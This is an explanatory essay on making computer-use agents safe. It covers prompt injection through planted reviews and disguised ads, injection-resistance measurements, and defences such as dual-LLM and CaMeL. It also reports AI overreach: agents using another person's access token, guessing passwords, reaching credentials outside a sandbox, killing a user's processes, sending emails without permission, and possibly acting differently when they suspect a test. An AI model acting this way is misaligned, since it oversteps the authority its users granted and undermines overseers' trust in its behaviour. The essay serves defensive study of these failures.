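# Architectures for Safe and Autonomous Computer-Use Agents

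## What computer-use agents do and how they go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent works in browsers and desktop programs until it finishes the task or gives up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such agents. They are appealing because of the range of software they can use. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) observe in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that an agent of this kind can use every application a human can operate, without anyone first building a special connection to it.

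This reach also makes them risky. An agent often works while signed in to someone's email, shopping or bank account, so it acts in that person's name. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake that would usually remain text in a chat window can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer in live software. Whether people can leave such agents to work alone, and if so, whether a better-trained model is enough or the system around it must also change, depends on how the agents work.

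### The observe-act loop

For example, a user might tell a computer-use agent, "Order the cheapest electric kettle with four stars or more and send it to my home address." The browser is already signed in to a shop that has saved the user's card details. The product page contains the shop's own text and buttons, customer reviews and two advertisements.

The model cannot see or press anything by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, captures the screen and applies the mouse and keyboard commands, as AI Engineer's *Computer Use* explains. One turn goes like this:

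1. The harness records an observation of the current page and passes it to the model.
2. The model reads the observation together with the request and the history so far, and outputs an action, such as a click at a particular point.
3. The harness carries out the action.
4. The page changes (or fails to), and the harness records a new observation.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step t, the computer is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ. A transition function T then gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), which produces the next observation. The loop runs until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or reaches a step limit. The process is "partially observable" because an observation can leave out part of the state. For example,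 a screenshot of the kettle page doesn't show what is further down the page or what the shop's server has recorded, so a "1" on the cart icon does not establish that the kettle has been ordered.

The observation can take several forms. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents three options: a screenshot; the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page; and the accessibility tree, a more compact structure that gives each element's role, text and properties. In WebArena's accessibility tree, a shop button appears as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent can answer `click [1582]`. An agent with only a screenshot would have to give coordinates.

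None of the three is complete. AI Engineer describes a demonstration with a deceptive button in which the DOM extract lacked an advertisement's sponsorship label because the label was part of an image. The screenshot included the label, but screenshots can miss context outside the visible area. The page can also change after the screenshot is taken. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the "Add to Cart" button down the page, a click at the button's old coordinates lands on something else.

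### Why a click has no fixed meaning

The same command can have different effects depending on what is on the screen. `click(340, 512)` might add a kettle to the cart on the kettle's product page, pay for the order on the checkout page, delete the home address in the address book, or send the message in a message form. If an advertisement occupies that spot, the click opens another company's site.

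Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a named tool such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`, whose name identifies the action and whose arguments identify the recipient. A short program between the model and the mailbox can check the `to` field against a list of contacts and block the email before it leaves the machine. If the same program receives `click(340, 512)`, it has only two coordinates. To decide whether to allow the click, it must work out which element will receive it, who put that element there and what the element will do. All of that information is in the page, and strangers wrote part of the page. Typing has the same problem, since keystrokes go to whichever field has the keyboard focus.

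The screen also mixes content from different sources. A mail tool can return a message as a separate item with a known sender, but in a screenshot a review and a notice from the shop are both just pixels. Seip and colleagues explain that an agent can't do much if its software treats the whole screen as untrusted, but is open to attack if the software trusts all of it.

Named tools also carry risk. A shell command or API call combines many small steps into one, and Chen and colleagues point out that it usually has more direct authority over files and networks than a click does. However, people and programs can inspect it more easily. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, the model may only output a click, but a stored login and a saved card turn that click into a purchase. A designer can therefore work on what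 the model chooses or on what the session is able to do.

### Hijacking, mistakes and overreach

The kettle errand can fail because somebody else takes control of it, or because the agent spoils it unaided.

Hijacking works mainly through prompt injection, in which someone plants text or images in material the agent reads to change what the agent does. For example, a stranger can post a "review" that is really an instruction, and the agent reads it because its task requires looking at reviews. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The attacker needs very little access. In the *WASP* tests (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can open an issue, write a post or leave a comment, as any member of the site could, but cannot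 change the layout or create pop-ups. An attack also doesn't have to contain a new instruction. Foerster and colleagues show that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can attract a click that the agent would otherwise have made elsewhere.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 long everyday and professional tasks. They handled buttons and menus well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own errors. Some also caused damage outside the task. One agent pushed a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting site, and published a secret access key along with it because the key was in a settings file. Another noticed that the disk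 had about 398 MB free, but still filled it by downloading 372 MB of audio. In the kettle errand, an agent might similarly forget the four-star condition, or press "Place order" twice because the confirmation page was slow.

Longer tasks make this worse. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one, it finishes a 30-step task about 74% of the time and a 318-step task about 4% of the time. The original OSWorld tasks typically take 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on the newer set. Real agents sometimes recover, so this rough calculation underestimates their success rates, but it explains why agents that look nearly perfect on short tasks can still be poor at long ones.

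Even a competent agent can overreach by doing more than its user authorised. For example, if the saved card fails, the agent might find another one in the user's email and pay with that. Developers now test for this. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), and most of them had no solution inside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks without its products' usual safeguards, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised goals in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both companies designed these tests to provoke overreach, so the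 percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, but they indicate that the tendency varies greatly between models only a version or two apart.

A defence against one kind of failure may do nothing for the other. A filter that searches for injected instructions would not have stopped the key from leaking, because nobody had injected any. Hiding the reviews from the model stops the malicious reviewer but doesn't make the double order any less likely. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can also carry out an attacker's task more reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as they did at others. A few measures cover both kinds of failure, such as a spending limit on the card, which caps the loss whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it.

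### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" has two senses in this field. Chen and colleagues write the agent as π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), where the policy π selects an action aₜ given an internal state hₜ, the current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. This is the *learned policy*, a way of choosing actions that the model acquired in training and that nobody wrote down as rules. If the user adds "spend no more than 40 dollars", the limit becomes another input to the model, as part of c, and the model will probably respect it.

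A *security policy* is an explicit rule, such as "this session may contact only the shop's servers" or "no order may exceed 40 dollars", that software outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a system for restricting browser agents, tested this kind of enforcement separately from the model's learned policy. The test used twelve scripts written to carry out attackers' goals directly on a GitLab site, as though the attacker already had complete control of the agent. The enforcement layer blocked all twelve.

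A closely related distinction is between deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence is fixed code that gives the same verdict on the same input, while a probabilistic defence relies on a model's judgement and therefore sometimes fails. Seip and colleagues classify safety training and safety classifiers (models that screen inputs or outputs) as probabilistic because they reduce the number of successful attacks but cannot rule them out.

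Commercial products mix the two. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists adversarial training (practice against attacks) and two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions. The other stops the task when it detects an injection, so it can be no more reliable than its detector. Deterministic rules can also be wrong, since a rule that allows every click on the shop's pages will always allow a click on a malicious link in a review.

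Researchers disagree about whether fixed rules can govern clicks. Foerster and colleagues argue that rules about meaning do not transfer to actions like clicking, so any protection against falsified values, such as a wrong screen position, must be probabilistic. Seip and colleagues attach a trust label to the region of the screen under the pointer and use fixed code to block clicks in untrusted regions. This restores a deterministic check, but the check depends on correct labels, and a language model proposes the rules that assign them.

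### Autonomy and how researchers test for it

Autonomy here means completing work without human intervention, though researchers count interventions in different ways. An agent that asks for approval before every click saves its user little effort. Seip and colleagues also warn that people who face repeated prompts start approving them without reading them, so the prompts no longer provide safety. An agent that runs all night without help but orders the wrong product is not autonomous in this sense either, because it has not completed the work.

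Repeatability therefore matters more than best performance. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Macs. The best set-up, which combined the model with a command line and ready-made recipes, solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 58.6% all four times, which is the more relevant figure for someone who plans to leave the agent unattended.

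OSWorld and WebArena are two of four older test suites that often come up in research on safer designs. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real operating system inside a virtual machine, with scripts that check the outcome. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. Both measure only ability, with no attacker present.

AgentDojo tests agents against an attacker. The agents call named tools for email, banking, travel and team chat instead of operating a screen. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, which shows when a defence stops attacks only by stopping the agent from working.

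WASP tests agents against 21 attacker goals on copies of GitLab and Reddit. It records separately whether the agent starts to follow the injected text and whether the attacker's goal is reached. In the first tests, agents started to follow the text in 16 to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Even so, a low attack rate on the original WASP is weak evidence of safety. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can finish one of the benchmark's tasks, posting a specified comment on an issue, without reading the issue description that contains the attack.

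Computer-use agents have improved quickly. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete system at 90.2% on the officially verified version. Those tasks take a person about two minutes, though. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 1.6 hours, and when the benchmark appeared in June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. Steel.dev has since listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% with partial credit, but that run used modified tasks and grading, so its results are not directly comparable with the June figure. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. The best agents now complete most of a long office task, but more often than not they leave some part undone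 or wrong.

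## How far a better-trained model goes on its own

Training the model to ignore injected instructions is the least disruptive way to protect a computer-use agent. The harness stays the same, the agent can still use every program, and the user has nothing to set up. If training worked well enough, there would be little reason to build a more elaborate defense.

Recent results make that a serious possibility. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. The Decoder noted that this result depended on two layers of protective software around the model, and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without them. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a rate of 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so the new model cut the success rate by almost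 nine tenths without the protective software.

### What Anthropic measured

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards are useful here because they distinguish three things that news reports tend to conflate: the surface under attack, the number of attempts the attacker gets, and whether added safeguards are running.

Anthropic tests agents on graphical interfaces and coding with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade plants injections in material that the agent reads during a task and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, the attacker gets ten attempts per scenario, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

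The added safeguards are mostly probes, small detectors that Anthropic trains on the model's internal representations. They flag incoming content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A stronger setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Except where marked otherwise, the models used extended thinking, or reasoning at length before acting.

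| Surface | Model | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% / 50.0% | 5.11% / 57.1% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% |
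| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10.0% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0.29% / 2.06% | 0.08% / 0.77% (no extended thinking) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.08% / 0.8% (auto mode) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% (auto mode) |

Only the rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are safe to compare. Opus 4.8 looks far worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks in coding and browsing because Anthropic introduced stronger attacks between the two, and Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.8 card against comparing its coding results with earlier ones. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against the model alone fell about thirteenfold in both graphical interfaces and coding, and more than eightfold in browsers.

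A separate benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers, supports the same conclusion. It covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Claude.

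Fable 5.1, a later model, did better still on this benchmark. But in the tests for its card, Anthropic let a classifier send some requests to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. Fable's result therefore reflects the product that customers get, and Opus 5's result is still the cleaner measurement of a model by itself.

Robustness also varies between surfaces in ways that are hard to predict. Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 5 in several areas, let through 0.82% of attempts in graphical interfaces and 0.45% in coding, but 29.7% in browsers. Sonnet 5 had the best browser result of the group, at 0.93%, but its rate in graphical interfaces was four times that of Opus 5. A model chosen for its coding score may therefore offer very little protection in browsers.

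### What the averages hide

Anthropic reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The second figure is surprisingly low. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 98% after only 20 attempts, and the probability of all 200 failing would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10¹⁷.

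The explanation is that the scenarios differ. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i. The single-attempt figure is the average of all the pᵢ. The 200-attempt figure is, if attempts are independent within a scenario, the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)²⁰⁰

This expression is already about 98% when pᵢ is 2%, and it approaches zero only when pᵢ is tiny. The 200-attempt figure therefore roughly measures how many scenarios the attacker can break at all, even if most attempts fail.

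The test seems to have had 14 scenarios. Anthropic gives that number in the Opus 4.8 card, and every 200-attempt result for Opus 4.6 in this test is a multiple of 1/14. So 78.6% means Shade succeeded at least once in eleven scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. If those three contributed nothing to the 17.8%, Shade's average chance of success in the eleven was about 23% per attempt.

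The three may still have been unsafe, since another attacker might have succeeded. Shade learns as it goes, which should make its later attempts better, but it may also use many of them on variations of an idea that was never going to work.

The same reasoning applies to the Opus 5 figure. Over 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.54% is about 15 successes out of 2,800, all in one scenario. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other thirteen, so the average describes neither case. If attempts are independent, a 7.5% success rate gives the attacker a 79% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. Someone deciding what to delegate would find it more useful to know what is unusual about the weak scenario and whether ordering a kettle resembles it.

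### Why zero is not a guarantee

A result of zero successful attacks is uncertain partly for statistical reasons. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Opus 5 with auto mode faced 1,290 browser attempts and none succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.23% per attempt. But these were ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not really independent. If we count scenarios instead, the test cannot rule out that attackers would succeed in about 2% of similar ones.

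Attackers don't have to stick to the attacks in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Anthropic cites this work when it warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

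Anthropic's own tests have since shown the same thing. The original version of Shade's graphical-interface attack had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The previous model had reached 0% on that version too, so Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The stronger version produced the 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 on the same kind of surface.

Something similar happened in coding. Shade could no longer break the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. With 200 attempts, the new attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of the coding scenarios. In browsers, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in the old automated test. Then professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, developed new attacks in more complex web environments, and Opus 4.8 without safeguards failed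 in 62.8% of them.

VentureBeat's summary of these results can mislead. It contrasted the 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding with the 78.6% in graphical interfaces and attributed the second figure to moving "that same attack" to a new surface. But the graphical test used the strengthened attacker, so some of the gap, perhaps most of it, may come from the attacker rather than the surface.

The newest results show real progress since those of Nasr and colleagues, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Strengthened attackers of the kind that had defeated earlier models succeeded much less often against Opus 5. However, Gray Swan had optimised the coding attacker on older models. The red-teamers had developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 apparently faced the same set, since the results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards match in both cards. The 0% with auto mode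 was therefore measured against attacks designed for an older model.

A live contest would be a harder test. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest for Opus 4.8, in which experts competed for prizes by attacking anonymized models. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 had not begun when Anthropic published the Opus 5 card.

In other ways the tests are tougher than real life. The attacker can practise on the exact scenario and fail 199 times without consequences. A criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose the attack. The Opus 4.6 test also used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always encounter the injection. On balance, the percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often agents will be hijacked in practice.

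### Is agent security a systems problem?

The main argument against relying on training is that security has to come from the system around the model, however good the model is. Training can make the model very unlikely to obey a review on the kettle page, but nobody can inspect the learned policy and prove that no wording will work. Unlike an accident, an attacker will search for that wording, so if the model is reliably safe in thirteen scenarios out of fourteen, the attacker will use the remaining one.

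Scale makes this worse because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Suppose an agent visits one malicious page a week, and each page has the 0.2% chance of success measured for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Its user would lose control of the agent about once in ten years, but among a million such users, about 2,000 would lose control every week. The failures would probably come in clusters, because all of those agents run the same model and wording that works on one is likely to work on many others.

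Updating to a newer model can make an agent easier to attack. Against the same attacker in graphical interfaces, Opus 4.7 without safeguards let through 0.46% of attempts and Opus 4.8 let through 7.14%. If a company had judged Opus 4.7 safe enough to run unattended and then installed Opus 4.8, these attacks would have succeeded about fifteen times as often. Mythos 5 also did worse in browsers than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had let through 5.9% of attempts on what appears to be the same test.

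At least some of this is deliberate. A model that is quick to flag text as an injection also flags more harmless text, which interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often than Opus 4.7, and considers it the better compromise despite its lower robustness. The company made a similar trade when it updated the browser safeguards for Opus 4.6. False alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of the earlier rate, while the share of attack attempts that succeeded in the test rose from 0.03% to 0.08%. Both decisions are sensible for a product, but they changed users' level of protection without giving users a choice.

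Training now appears to make a substantial difference against a determined attacker, contrary to one common version of the systems argument. An attacker with 200 attempts per scenario broke half of the graphical scenarios on Opus 4.8 and one in fourteen on Opus 5. This improvement did not require restricting what the agent could do. Training also helps in situations that no written rule covers, and any fixed rule strict enough to stop every attack would also block many useful tasks.

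Better training still puts no upper limit on the damage a failure can do, and the acceptable failure rate depends on that damage. A 0.2% risk per malicious page may be fine if the worst outcome is an unwanted kettle that the user can return, but it is hard to accept if the agent can empty a savings account. Training lowers the failure rate, while the possible damage depends on what the session can access, which somebody has to decide outside the model.

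Probes and classifiers sit outside the model, but they are also probabilistic defences rather than firm limits, and their record is mixed. In browsers, auto mode cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and it seems unlikely that a single round of further training would have done as much. In graphical interfaces, the probes lowered the number of successful attempts, but a patient attacker still broke eight scenarios on Opus 4.8 with the probes and seven without them. The extra scenario was broken by a single lucky attempt in 200. On Opus 5, the attacker broke one scenario with or without the probes.

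One layer of auto mode checks incoming content and the other checks outgoing actions. Anthropic says that they fail independently and that an attack has to defeat both. If each missed 5% of attacks and the misses were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. But an attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task might fool both at once, and then the combined miss rate would be closer to 5%. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging evidence that the layers complement each other on known attacks but doesn't establish that they do so on new ones.

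Stronger forms of the systems approach try to avoid this dependence on judgement, for instance by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, or by having separate software check each action. Whether they succeed, and how many tasks the agent can still finish, depends on the details of each design. For now, Opus 5 has raised the standard such designs must meet. A design that blocks half of the user's tasks to stop attacks that already fail 99.5% of the time needs a good reason, and the best reason is the size of the loss a successful attack could cause.

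### Overreach without an attacker

An agent that ignored every injection could still do things its user never authorised. The evidence for training is strong in one respect here, because a filter has no malicious text to find and preventing these actions depends mostly on the model's own judgement.

The Opus 4.6 card describes how early versions of the model behaved when Anthropic's staff used them. In one case, staff asked the agent to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another, it thought a process it had started was broken and shut down all the user's processes on that machine. In tests, to finish a task, it also occasionally sent emails without permission. Changing the prompt reduced such behaviour in coding but not in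 graphical interfaces, so an instruction like "ask before you do anything unusual" would have been weak protection for a computer-use agent.

Later models are more restrained. Anthropic found much less reckless behaviour in Opus 5. Its monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to enter a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. In every case the model was trying to complete the user's task. One early version guessed passwords after somebody had accidentally logged it out. The risk is higher over a long task because it involves many outputs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 318-step task with one output per step could have up to a 3% chance of containing such an attempt, or less if the attempts cluster in a few tasks.

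The improvement is uneven. Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did, and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In the kettle errand, a model might have become less likely to search for a second credit card but no better at respecting the 40-dollar limit.

In Anthropic's sandbox test, the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security also reports 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Since most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, the better models must usually have given up or reported failure, which is what a user would want from an agent whose saved card has been declined. Still, Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in more than fifty of the more than 1,800 scenarios.

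The 3.1% figure may be too low. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and if it is more careful when it suspects a test, the figure understates the problem. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The same concern applies to Fable 5.2, the publicly available version, because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable's extra safeguards target misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so they may not detect an agent that uses someone else's password to finish an expense report.

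In both the sandbox test and the GitHub case, the agent used poor judgement and had a credential within reach. Training made Mythos 5.2 far less likely to take one. Opus 4.6 could not have used the GitHub token if nobody had left it on that internal system, however hard it tried to finish the task.

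## Writing the whole plan before seeing the screen

A model cannot follow an instruction it never reads, but the kettle errand involves reading the shop's pages, and strangers wrote parts of them. Several designs therefore split the agent into two models. One reads the pages, and only the other, which never sees them, decides what to do.

### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this division for assistants that handle email. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send or delete messages. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is an ordinary program that sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results in named variables.

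To summarise the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the message and store it as `$VAR1`, have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, store the result as `$VAR2`, and display `$VAR2`. The privileged model works only with the variable names, so an instruction in the email to delete the whole inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything.

Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer in one case, when the controller can confirm that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories. Such an answer has no room for an instruction. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong category, and this becomes a serious problem once a plan depends on dozens of such answers.

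Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming error can undo the protection by letting untrusted text reach the privileged model.

### CaMeL, and the difference between steps and values

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the pattern itself. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. If the notes contain an attacker's text, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there while still following every step of its plan.

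The dual-LLM pattern provides control-flow integrity, meaning that outside content cannot add steps to the plan or change its logic. The theft of Bob's document is a data-flow attack, which corrupts a value the plan uses without changing the plan itself.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses both. The privileged model writes all the steps at once, as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. To remind Bob of a meeting, the program fetches an email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and calls `send_email` with that address. The interpreter tags each value with "capabilities" that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the tags. Because the address came from an email, the policy might allow the message if the address is a known contact and otherwise ask the user. Somebody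 has to write and maintain those policies, and each request for approval takes the user's attention.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to examine this trade-off in small model agents. The proofs compare each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent would not. A dual-LLM agent without tags is not secure, because the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan sends out. CaMeL-style tags make the agent secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor also refuses the honest reply that the user wanted.

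### Planning for a screen nobody has looked at

CaMeL was designed for named tools like `send_email`. A computer-use agent normally looks at the latest screenshot before it chooses each click, which a planner that can't see the screen cannot do. CaMeL-NOVA, the adaptation by Foerster and colleagues, addresses this by including steps in the plan that check the screen. It assumes that although screens vary endlessly, the situations that can arise at any one step are few enough to list. For example, the page may have loaded, a cookie notice may be covering it, or the browser may not be open.

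NOVA stands for Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action. For the kettle errand, a simplified piece of such a plan could look like this:

```python
# Observe
page = summarize_screenshot_content("Which page is open?")

# Verify
ready = verify_hypothesis(
    observation=page.text,
    hypothesis="A kettle's product page is open, with an Add to Cart button")

# Act
if ready.status == "OK":
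    button = find("the shop's Add to Cart button")
    if button.start is not None:
        left_single(button.start, "Add the kettle to the cart")
    else:
        scroll("down")
else:
    box = find("the shop's own search box")
    if box.start is not None:
        left_single(box.start, "Focus the search box")
        type_text("electric kettle\n")
```

The planner writes all of this before the harness takes any screenshots. When the interpreter reaches the first command, it passes the current screen to the quarantined vision model and stores the summary in `page`. `verify_hypothesis` then gives the summary and the planner's prediction to a quarantined language model, with a fixed prompt to compare the two and do nothing else. The language model returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. If the result is OK, the vision model looks for the button and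 the interpreter clicks at the coordinates the model returns.

Suppose a review on the page tells the agent to email the user's card number to a stranger. The review may well influence the summary, but the program has no line that sends an email, and neither quarantined model can add such a line.

Real plans need many more fallbacks. For the task "Browse the natural products database", GPT-5's plan had separate branches for an open website, the desktop, an empty browser tab and any other screen, and it checked for cookie notices at three points. Gemini 3 Pro's plan had fewer branches and tended to go back to a search engine to look for databases from the model's training data rather than explore the site that was already open.

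Foerster and colleagues compared hundreds of plans for OSWorld with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents call named tools. The table gives averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, generic instructions | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

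Roughly half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given occasion, but they are worth including. On 60 tasks, with up to three attempts each, plans written from generic instructions solved 11 and CaMeL-NOVA plans solved 35. The branches weaken security, however, because at each of the 24 listed in the last row of the table, the content of the screen affects which path the program takes.

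This design doesn't work for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted text. If the user says "do whatever Julia's email asks", the planner has no way to list the steps because it cannot read the email.

### What the OSWorld results compare

In their summary, Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves small open models by up to 19%. For both figures, the protected agent was allowed more than one attempt at each task, while the unprotected agent had one attempt of at most 15 steps.

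| Agent | Tasks counted | Unprotected, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it solved unprotected | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%), up to five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 369 | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%), up to three |

The 57% is the share of Claude's 109 solved tasks that the protected version also solved within five attempts. With one attempt, the protected version solved 28.4% of them. The one-attempt figure probably exaggerates how much the design reduces performance, because the unprotected agent would also have failed some of the 109 if it had run again, and the count leaves out any tasks that only the protected agent could solve. However, the unprotected agent was itself held back by having only 15 steps. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, while Claude's published score with 50 steps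 is 58.1%.

The 19% gain for UI-TARS, a small open model, is the relative increase from 24.4% to 29.0%. Both percentages include 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot check automatically and counts as successes by default. With those 30 still included and one attempt each, the protected agent scores 81 of 369 and the unprotected agent 90, so the gain becomes a small loss. The protected agent also used a much larger model as its planner. On a first attempt, therefore, a strong planner that cannot see the screen did about as well as a small model that can.

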